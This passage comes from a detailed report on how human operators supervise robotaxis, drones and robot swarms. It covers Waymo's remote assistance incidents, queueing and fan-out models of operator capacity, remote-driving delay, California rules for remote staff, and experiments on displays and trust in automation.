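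Markey's office used this case to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice. The assurance is plausible when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. But when a car requests help because its software can't determine whether a bus has its signals on, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In this case, the car was responding correctly to its uncertainty until the agent gave it the wrong answer.

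Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US license and whether a slow connection caused the error. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause. The NTSB has not yet said what was. Possible explanations include a poor camera view, a hurried answer and a badly worded question. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage them to hurry.

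A single case is not enough to tell how often agents are wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so human drivers on the spot did no better. But a company could reduce the risk with little delay by having the software require a second person to agree before the car passes a possible school bus. Waiting for a bus that has already switched off its lights takes only a few seconds, while passing one that is loading could kill a child.

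### How many cars 70 people can help

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This ratio does not measure fan-out, the number of vehicles that one operator can direct, because Waymo's agents do not follow particular cars.

Waymo has not published how long an agent spends on a request. If the average is 30 seconds, the limit is easy to calculate:

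- One agent: 3,600 ÷ 30 = 120 requests per hour
- 70 agents: 70 × 120 = 8,400 requests per hour, or 140 per minute
- Per car: 8,400 ÷ 3,000 = 2.8 requests per hour, or one every 21 minutes

The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 miles every hour. At their limit, the agents could therefore answer one request for every 2.8 miles driven. Driverless cars should need help much less often than that, so the agents probably have plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day.

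Queues form even when requests are below the limit, because requests arrive unevenly. Agents may sit idle for one minute and receive 200 questions in the next, and they cannot use the idle minute to answer them. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centers, gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and handling times vary around 30 seconds. The last column is for the same 70 agents split into seven groups of ten, each handling a different type of request.

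| Share of capacity in use | Requests per hour | Average wait, one group of 70 | Average wait, seven groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,720 | 0.1 s | 6 s |
| 90% | 7,560 | 1.2 s | 20 s |
| 95% | 7,980 | 5 s | 50 s |
| 99% | 8,316 | 39 s | almost 5 min |

A large group of agents can keep waits short until nearly all of them are busy, because someone is usually about to finish. Waits are much longer with small specialist groups, because a request can wait for one specialist while others are idle. Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type, so its actual waits should fall between the two columns if many agents hold several certifications.

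The formula also assumes that each car's request is independent of the others. This fails when one event leads many cars to request help at once. If 280 cars requested help at the same moment, 70 agents would need two minutes to answer them all, even if no other car needed help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

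Waymo (2026) described the power outage in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began calling some cars back because its depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

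Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help, an average of just under two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but 1,593 is the number of stops, not cars.

Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasized that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but did not mention the number of long stops. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company at first treated that number as confidential and released it at the end of January, after a judge had reprimanded it for withholding the information. The two figures cannot be combined into a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

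According to the filing, more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This fits the 62 manual retrievals, about 4% of the total, that a spokesperson later reported to KQED. The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted, but the answer gave no times. The 96% would include a car that blocked an intersection for 25 minutes before driving away.

City officials described more serious effects than Waymo did. Waymo said in its filing that it could not speculate about emergency crews' experience, and mentioned two cars that crews had moved by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes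 on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Managers were slow to react, but the cars' design also contributed, because the queue was created by a rule that made them wait for confirmation. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced such checks when its fleet was much smaller.

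Stalled cars can also make a queue worse. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noted in a post for Stanford CIS that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may tell one to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer, so someone has to decide which car should move first.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the December queue, and reducing requests is more effective than hiring enough people for a rare peak. They would help less in an earthquake or a flood that disrupted the cars in some other way. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people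 it had added. Another said that the agents' location had made no difference during the power cut, which is plausible, since a delay of a tenth of a second matters little when a car is waiting for minutes.

### Why delay limits remote driving

Remote driving could have cleared some of those intersections. A firefighter could have phoned the company, and a distant driver could have backed the car out of the way. Most companies nevertheless rule out remote driving, in large part because of delay.

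A remote driver sees the road as it was when the camera recorded it, and the car receives the driver's response later still. Both delays count, so the round trip is what matters. During it the car travels:

distance = speed × delay

| Speed | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 25 mph | 1.1 m | 3.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 65 mph | 2.9 m | 8.7 m | 14.5 m |

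At Waymo's typical delays, a round trip would take about 300 ms from its US centers and 500 ms from the Philippines. A car driven from the Philippines at 25 mph would travel more than its own length during that delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Delay also makes steering harder, because a driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect tends to turn it further, then has to correct the other way, and the car weaves. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance.

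Driving slowly is the simplest way to limit the effect of communication delay. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 meters during a 300 ms delay, which is manageable if the operator can see all around the car. Tesla also requires a connection check before the car accepts commands. The connection could still fail during the maneuver, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

Security is another reason to avoid direct control. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely, which means an intruder in its network could not do so either. However, if the software cannot move a truck, the truck has to wait for someone to reach it.

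### Tesla's Cybercab and other cars without a steering wheel

A stalled car is harder to move when it has no controls for a person to use. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of its Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In San Francisco, emergency workers moved at least two stalled Waymos out of the way by hand. A police officer who finds a stalled Cybercab can't get in and drive it away, so Tesla's remote operators or a tow truck may have to move it. Tesla's limited form of remote driving is therefore more useful for this car than for one with ordinary controls.

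Many parts of the US safety standards are written for a car with a driver. Tesla certified that the Cybercab complies with these standards. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the technical basis for that certification, including how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (an estimated 1,000 vehicles; NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Zoox instead obtained federal approval to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026).

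### Rules for remote staff

In April 2026, California adopted the most detailed state rules discussed here. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit. The state dropped a proposal to require one for remote assistants too, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants must have training and a valid driver's license, and must be able to immobilize the car. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed that a foreign license counts (California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026)). Waymo can therefore keep using its staff in the Philippines.

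Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the staff who answer must know the vehicle's situation. The rule is a response to the 53 minutes on hold. Companies can easily meet it on a normal day, but the next event that produces dozens of calls in an hour will test whether they can still do so.

Under the new reporting rules, companies must report each "immobilization," which California defines as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The definition doesn't cover a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, then drives on. More than 96% of the long stops during the power cut would have gone unreported under this rule, although the utilities commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more.

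Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistants' qualifications, location or response times. In July 2026 the federal government was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, had argued after the power cut that regulators also need to control how companies use remote help (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A required second check might have prevented the Austin agent's wrong answer, which a rule on the car's behavior alone would not have done.

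## How many unmanned vehicles one operator can direct

A remote assistant helps cars that already have a destination and can usually navigate to it without help. An operator directing several drones, ground robots or boats also decides where they go and what they do there, which usually takes more attention.

### The crew behind one drone

A Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, has a crew of two on the ground, a pilot who flies it and a sensor operator who aims its cameras. Filling both seats around the clock takes more than eight people working 40-hour weeks. Mechanics service the aircraft, analysts study the video, and a separate crew near the runway has traditionally handled takeoff and landing. In 2011 the Air Force said that keeping a Predator, an older model of drone, in the air for 24 hours took 168 people.

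Aircraft without a pilot on board still need people to operate them. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) surveyed 53 publications for Canada's defense department in *Human – Robot Interaction Literature Review*. They found that most unmanned vehicles needed several people each and that no military had yet had one person direct several vehicles in operations. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines, cites a later DARPA baseline of at least one operator per military drone.

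One pilot can fly several aircraft without reducing the number of other people needed to support them. In the 2000s the Air Force developed a control station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators, but each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. Four aircraft therefore needed five people at the controls instead of eight, and they still produced four streams of video for the analysts.

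### Neglect time and interaction time

How many vehicles one person can direct depends on how long each can be left alone and how long it takes to help one. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University combined the two in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They started with the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

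attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively, is 1 divided by this share. That simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explained the formula as a scheduling problem. While one robot works alone, the operator can help others. Neglect time divided by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can help during that time, and the 1 is added for the original robot.

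Suppose a drone can search a field for 90 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and each instruction takes 30 seconds:

- Attention demand: 30 ÷ (30 + 90) = 25%
- Fan-out: 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4

The operator spends two minutes instructing drones A, B, C and D in turn. Drone A can operate alone for 90 seconds, and that time runs out just as the operator finishes with drone D.

An ordinary car has almost no neglect time because it needs steering nearly constantly while it is moving. Its fan-out is therefore about 1, meaning that one person can drive only one car at a time.

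In practice a drone may have to wait for help. The operator may be busy with another drone or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They counted the time an operator needs to reorient as part of the interaction. If waiting and reorientation together add 15 seconds to each intervention, the fan-out in the example falls to 90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3.

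### Why the formula gives an upper bound

Four drones would keep the operator in the example busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Even three drones would exceed that level, since they would keep the operator busy 75% of the time on a perfect timetable.

Real vehicles can also need help at the same time. The table uses the same averages, 90 seconds alone and 30 seconds of help, but both times vary at random. Its figures come from a standard queueing model originally developed for mechanics who look after several machines.

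| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Drones working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 8 s | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 18 s | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s | 2.4 |
| 6 | 95% | 70 s | 2.8 |

Going from four drones to six more than doubles the wait and adds less than half a working drone. Whether the wait matters depends on the vehicle. A hovering drone with a full battery can safely wait 31 seconds, but a fixed-wing aircraft heading toward restricted airspace may not be able to. The table also shows that waiting time grows with the size of the team, so a figure measured with three drones can't be used to predict the wait with ten.

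The basic formula covers only identical vehicles with independent tasks. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose an operator with three of these drones also receives a ground robot that needs 30 seconds of help after every 40 seconds alone. The robot takes up 43% of the operator's time and the drones 75%, a total of 118%, so the operator cannot manage this team, although four drones seemed just manageable.

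Switching between vehicles also takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divided an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and recalling a robot's situation takes longer when the robots' situations are very different. A robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up.

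Operators may also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing them until they got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced neglect time with two quantities, the time a robot can actually operate alone and the time the operator thinks it can. The study found that two widely used older models overestimated fan-out. The further the operator's estimate was from the robot's real ability, the further the team fell short of its potential. Better software may thus do little to increase fan-out until operators learn how far they can rely on it.

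### Simulated robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested their ideas with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Early volunteers often made little effort, so the researchers organized races with cash prizes for groups of eight people. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number active. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle. Others bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to their goal, and the most capable planned a path around whatever they could sense nearby.

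| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles | Fan-out, many obstacles and a small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

A person using the same controls could keep from one to nine robots active, depending on the software, the maze and the display. A figure for fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep active, is hard to interpret without these details. The simulated robots never broke down or crashed, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

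A high fan-out can also be a bad sign. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots reached obstacles sooner. Multiplying fan-out by speed gives a rough measure of the ground covered, and by that measure the faster robots covered about 80% more. Olsen and Goodrich had warned that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful. Extra robots can also be pointless when there is too little for them to do, such as when ten robots search for two targets.

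### Four drones and the problems operators missed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times directly. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defenses. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in the easier half-hour session and 13 times in the harder one. The operator also answered questions from a simulated commander.

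Each person used one of four displays. The most basic was a table of times, and another showed those times on a color-coded timeline. A third also predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The most automated display armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

On average, a drone waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed anything. Sometimes an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

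In the harder session, adding the queues and unnoticed problems to the formula cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The display that fired automatically had the smallest reduction, so operators still lost track even with heavy automation. The display with recommendations did badly under heavy workload because its users became absorbed in fixing busy periods that the computer predicted for later and neglected drones that needed immediate help.

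Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is weak evidence. The large share of unnoticed problems is more convincing because it hardly differed between displays. It also suggests that a queueing calculation like the one above is too optimistic, since such a calculation assumes that the operator always knows which drones are waiting.

### One operator with a ground vehicle and a drone

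Adding a second vehicle can create work even if the operator never steers it. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied 33 people supervising a simulated ground vehicle with a drone scouting about ten seconds ahead. The participants watched videos of two missions. The ground vehicle made all the decisions in one mission, while in the other it stopped at possible obstacles, such as a parked truck, and the participant chose whether to let it continue or take over.

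In some scenes, the drone's outdated picture showed the truck or fallen logs blocking the way, while the ground vehicle's current view showed a clear path. Participants chose to take over in 31.8% of these scenes (about 42 of 132 decisions), compared with 7.6% (about 10 of 132) when the two views agreed. The path was clear in every scene of both kinds, so the outdated picture roughly quadrupled unnecessary takeovers.

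Participants took 3.6 seconds on average to decide, and conflicting pictures did not make them significantly slower. They rated their mental workload at just over 6 on a 20-point scale whether or not they made the decisions, but their sense of responsibility rose from 2.9 to 3.9 out of 7 when they made them. They considered the drone's information much less reliable than the ground vehicle's, but only three said they would rather have done without it. Several liked knowing what was coming.

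Nobody in this study drove a vehicle after choosing to take over, so it does not show how long the interventions would have lasted. The drone was also only a moving camera. The result concerns neglect time in the fan-out formula. A second source of information can shorten how long people are willing to leave a vehicle alone, even when the vehicle is doing well.

### One hundred robots in a mock town

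DARPA's OFFSET program used far more than four vehicles at a time. From 2017 to 2021, teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into military training towns to search buildings and find targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on the program's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two trained commanders took turns directing their team's swarm.

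The swarm worked because a single command covered many robots. If each of 100 robots needed its own 30-second command, each would have to work alone for 99 × 30 seconds, or about 50 minutes, before its next turn, which is longer than a small drone's battery usually lasts. If the commander instead directed ten groups of ten with one command each, each group would have to work alone for only four and a half minutes.

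The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. To inspect a building, the commander selected it and ordered a "Surveil" tactic. The software chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, and the drones planned their own routes. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over automatically. Before the mission, the team used a planning tool to prepare and simulate a plan in several phases, which the commander could then start all at once or in parts.

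Sensors and software estimated the commanders' workload throughout the shifts. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues also reported that workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, which is consistent with that low percentage if the overloads were short. When the overloads happened may matter more than how much of the shift they took up, because commanders are likely to be busiest when the robots most need a decision.

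The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can keep a large swarm on task, but weaker evidence about combat or disaster relief. Printed markers that the robots could easily recognize stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. The commanders had a reliable data link, although individual robots sometimes lost contact. The workload estimates relied on a model for the visual part, a real weakness because the commanders worked in a virtual-reality headset. The exercise did not include a comparison with a larger command crew, and other work, including planning and setting out the robots, came before the commander's part. Another OFFSET team set out to test one operator with more than 150 vehicles at the same event, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

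Swarms also change size as robots fail or new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its color. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight, but changes of two or four had little consistent effect on it. After a small decrease, people tended to find the task harder than when the swarm had been the smaller size all along.

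The results suggest adding drones a few at a time, and not expecting the operator's workload to fall immediately when a few leave. But software can easily report a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. They also consider it impractical to name one manageable swarm size for all tasks.

### Individual commands, plays and group goals

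Commanding each vehicle separately gives the operator the most control. The operator knows each vehicle's instructions and can correct a mistake precisely. However, the other vehicles have to wait, and an operator concentrating on one may miss a problem with another. This method suits a few vehicles with very different jobs, or a moment when one vehicle is doing something delicate.

With preset plays, the operator chooses a maneuver that the vehicles already know and adjusts the details. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea for unmanned vehicles in the 2000s, borrowing the "playbook" from American football. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams likewise compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small changes to it. One command, such as "Surveil this building", replaces dozens of separate instructions, and the swarm's behavior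 should be fairly predictable because the commander has practiced the play.

The commander doesn't see the choices the software makes in carrying out a play, and so may not know which drone is covering which wall, or that the only one with a suitable camera is nearly out of power. In the OFFSET system, a synthetic voice could announce "Surveil failed," and the commander then had to find out why. Plays also work only for situations that somebody anticipated. If the building has partly collapsed, the closest available play may be the wrong one, and the operator has to go back to commanding the drones individually in an already difficult situation.

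Setting a goal for the group takes the fewest commands. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system, tested at an earlier OFFSET exercise, that lets the user mark important areas on a tablet. The robots then communicate with one another so that the swarm as a whole spends the right amount of time in each area. If a robot drops out, the operator does not have to reassign the others. The researchers expected the system to reduce mental workload but had not yet measured this effect.

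When robots are given goals as a group, it is harder to tell a sensible decision from a fault. A robot that leaves a marked area may be making room for another robot, or it may be lost. Someone also has to check what the group reports. In DARPA's underground robot contest, each team could have only one human supervisor. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that had planned for very little human involvement. At its first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or the wrong locations. The team found that quick interventions, such as sending a robot to look more closely at something, sometimes helped, but the supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

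In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) similarly concluded from three experiments that group commands were necessary for directing large teams but reduced the operator's ability to observe and redirect individual members. Designers therefore have to decide how closely the operator needs to see each vehicle. This might not matter much for drones carrying parcels, but it matters more for armed drones, because an operator who can't tell which drone is about to fire can't stop it.

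Some systems change the control method during the mission. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

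Those final minutes probably limit how many drones one operator can direct. If a drone flies alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of manual control, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 11. But if five arrive together, the last one waits eight minutes, possibly within range of enemy fire. Staggered takeoffs help prevent this by spacing out the arrivals. According to the ministry, the system helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month. The increase could also have come from more drones, better weather or a quieter stretch of front, and the announcement does not separate these causes.

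## What displays, warnings and controls should tell the operator

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited for help mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed it. Drivers of partly automated cars also look away, and a driver who takes over after reading needs about half a minute to settle back into driving. A better display can reduce how much operators and drivers have to work out once they look, although it can't make them more vigilant.

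The human limits in earlier sections translate into five things an operator needs to know.

| What the operator needs to know | Why | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | People act on the mode they remember | A small "AUTO" icon | "Car is steering. Watch the road." |
| What the machine has detected | A person can't correct an unseen mistake | A generic animation of a car on a road | Outlines around the detected vehicles and pedestrians |
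| What it will do next | Anticipation is hard to recover after looking away | Nothing until the maneuver begins | The planned path or next turn |
| How sure it is | People trust too much or too little | The same picture in fog and in sunshine | "Glare is blocking the front camera" |
| What the person can do, and by when | Working out the options uses up the time | "System error 214" | "Choose a route within 40 seconds" |

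These requirements must share one screen and the operator's visual attention. In several experiments, meeting more of them at once did not help or made things worse.

### A lever with two functions

Mode confusion occurs when a person gives a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. In April 2006 it caused a crash that destroyed a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection was using near Nogales, Arizona. The control station had two nearly identical consoles, and either could fly the aircraft or operate its camera. The same lever controlled the engine's fuel supply when a console was set to fly the aircraft, and the camera's iris (the opening that lets in light) when it was set to operate the camera.

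The pilot's console froze, so he switched control of the aircraft to the other console. The lever there was in its middle position, which had been holding the camera's iris steady. Once that console was flying the aircraft, the same position shut off the fuel. The engine stopped, and the pilot did not work out why the aircraft was losing height. It crashed without hurting anyone.

The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, and the NTSB named his failure to follow it as a probable cause. But a checklist is weak protection when a control's function changes. The software could have blocked the transfer while the lever was at "fuel off," or kept the old engine setting until the pilot deliberately moved the lever.

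In many cars with partial automation, turning the wheel firmly cancels the automatic steering but leaves the automatic speed control on. If the only sign is an icon that turns from green to gray, the driver may believe that the car is still steering. A change like this needs a sound or a vibration, because the driver may be looking elsewhere.

### Too much trust and too little

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is the standard account of why people rely on machines too much or too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust it too much accept its mistakes, while those who trust it too little reject its output even when it is correct.

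*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) summarizes Lee and See's three bases for trust as performance, process and purpose. For a hands-free car, performance is how well it has driven so far, process is how it works (cameras that need a clear view, for example), and purpose is what the engineers built it for, such as highway driving. A driver who judges by performance alone will trust the car more after every uneventful trip, even when the next trip is in fog.

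*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of operators trusting software too much. Sixty people guided a simulated convoy while software suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. People who saw only the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted 1.14. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, and accepted 2.65. The age was accurate, but people had no clear way to use it.

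The group that made the fewest of these mistakes also gave the software the lowest trust ratings. Designers who judge a display by how much people trust the system could therefore choose the wrong one. The benefit of giving reasons also depended on what else people knew. In a second experiment, the map showed hazards on both the suggested and current routes, and giving reasons made little difference.

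Pilots in a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter trusted automated advice too little. The advice was about ice on the aircraft and came with the software's current confidence in it. Pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). The low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time, so rejecting it worked on average, but pilots also rejected good advice without checking it.

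### Three levels of explanation

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an automated assistant should show its operator. They called it situation awareness-based agent transparency, and its three levels follow Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Suppose the software recommends sending a boat to search a harbor:

- Level 1 is the current state, goal and plan: "Send Boat 2 to the harbor."
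- Level 2 is the reasoning: "Boat 2 is slower than the drone, but its sensor works in fog."
- Level 3 is the predicted result and its uncertainty: "Arrival in 12 minutes. Fog could add 5."

Chen and colleagues did not think every situation needs all three. An operator in a hurry might need only the plan and the predicted result, although Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

The best-known experiment based on the model is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants planned missions for a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, completing eight missions with each of three displays. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions.

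This table uses the rates Bhaskara reports. The first row is worked back from the improvements she gives, and the last column combines the two rates for five right plans and three wrong ones.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

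People who saw only the plan did little better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting the preferred plan. Showing the reasons for a plan helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Adding information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Neither workload nor response time increased.

The software in this experiment was wrong because it did not take into account outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Its explanations were always accurate, so participants could compare them with the orders it had left out, which is much easier than finding a mistake in an explanation.

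### When more information did not help

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested the harder case, in which the fuller explanation contained the same mistake as the advice. In the experiment, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. If the software overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol would be missing from its chart.

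The fuller explanation helped the students accept correct advice, and they decided faster and reported less workload. It did not help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree. Spotting a missing symbol takes effort, and a detailed chart can look convincing even when it is wrong.

Half of the students also saw a label marking the software as "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When the software was only somewhat confident, these students caught more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

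Other results are similarly mixed:

- Fuller explanations improved decisions but did not offset the harm from cutting the time limit from 25 seconds to 12, according to *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*.
- In one study that Bhaskara reviewed, people understood a simulated robot better when they saw its predicted outcomes, but adding uncertainty symbols removed the clear advantage.
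- Operators performed better as a display for unmanned vehicles showed them more, but it seemed to become less usable when it included uncertainty, according to *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016).
- A meta-analysis of ten studies by Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that this kind of information improves performance on average.

My reading of these results would be too neat if it were a law, but they fit a simple pattern.

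An explanation helps operators most when they can check it against information the software doesn't have, and much less when it only gives them more to read.

### Displays for silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display could help drivers when the software misses a hazard and gives no warning. They put 48 drivers in a simulator of a partly automated (Level 2) car that overlaid graphics on the road ahead. Each driver had one of four displays:

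- no added graphics
- boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds
- both the boxes and the path

Half of the drivers drove by day and half at night. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The only clue the car gave was a missing box or a planned path that ran straight through the hazard.

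Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events with a recorded outcome. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Drivers with only the boxes rated their own situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers without graphics, and 0.45 points higher than drivers with both the boxes and the path. Ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7. Drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the displays helped indirectly, by improving awareness.

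The evidence for this indirect effect is fairly weak. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, and a driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may well report having been aware. A link between awareness and performance is still plausible, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) found a moderate link across 87 studies. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a useful direct effect.

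Lighting and visibility mattered more than the display. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view. Awareness was lower at night in Wang and colleagues' results, although they describe it as heightened.

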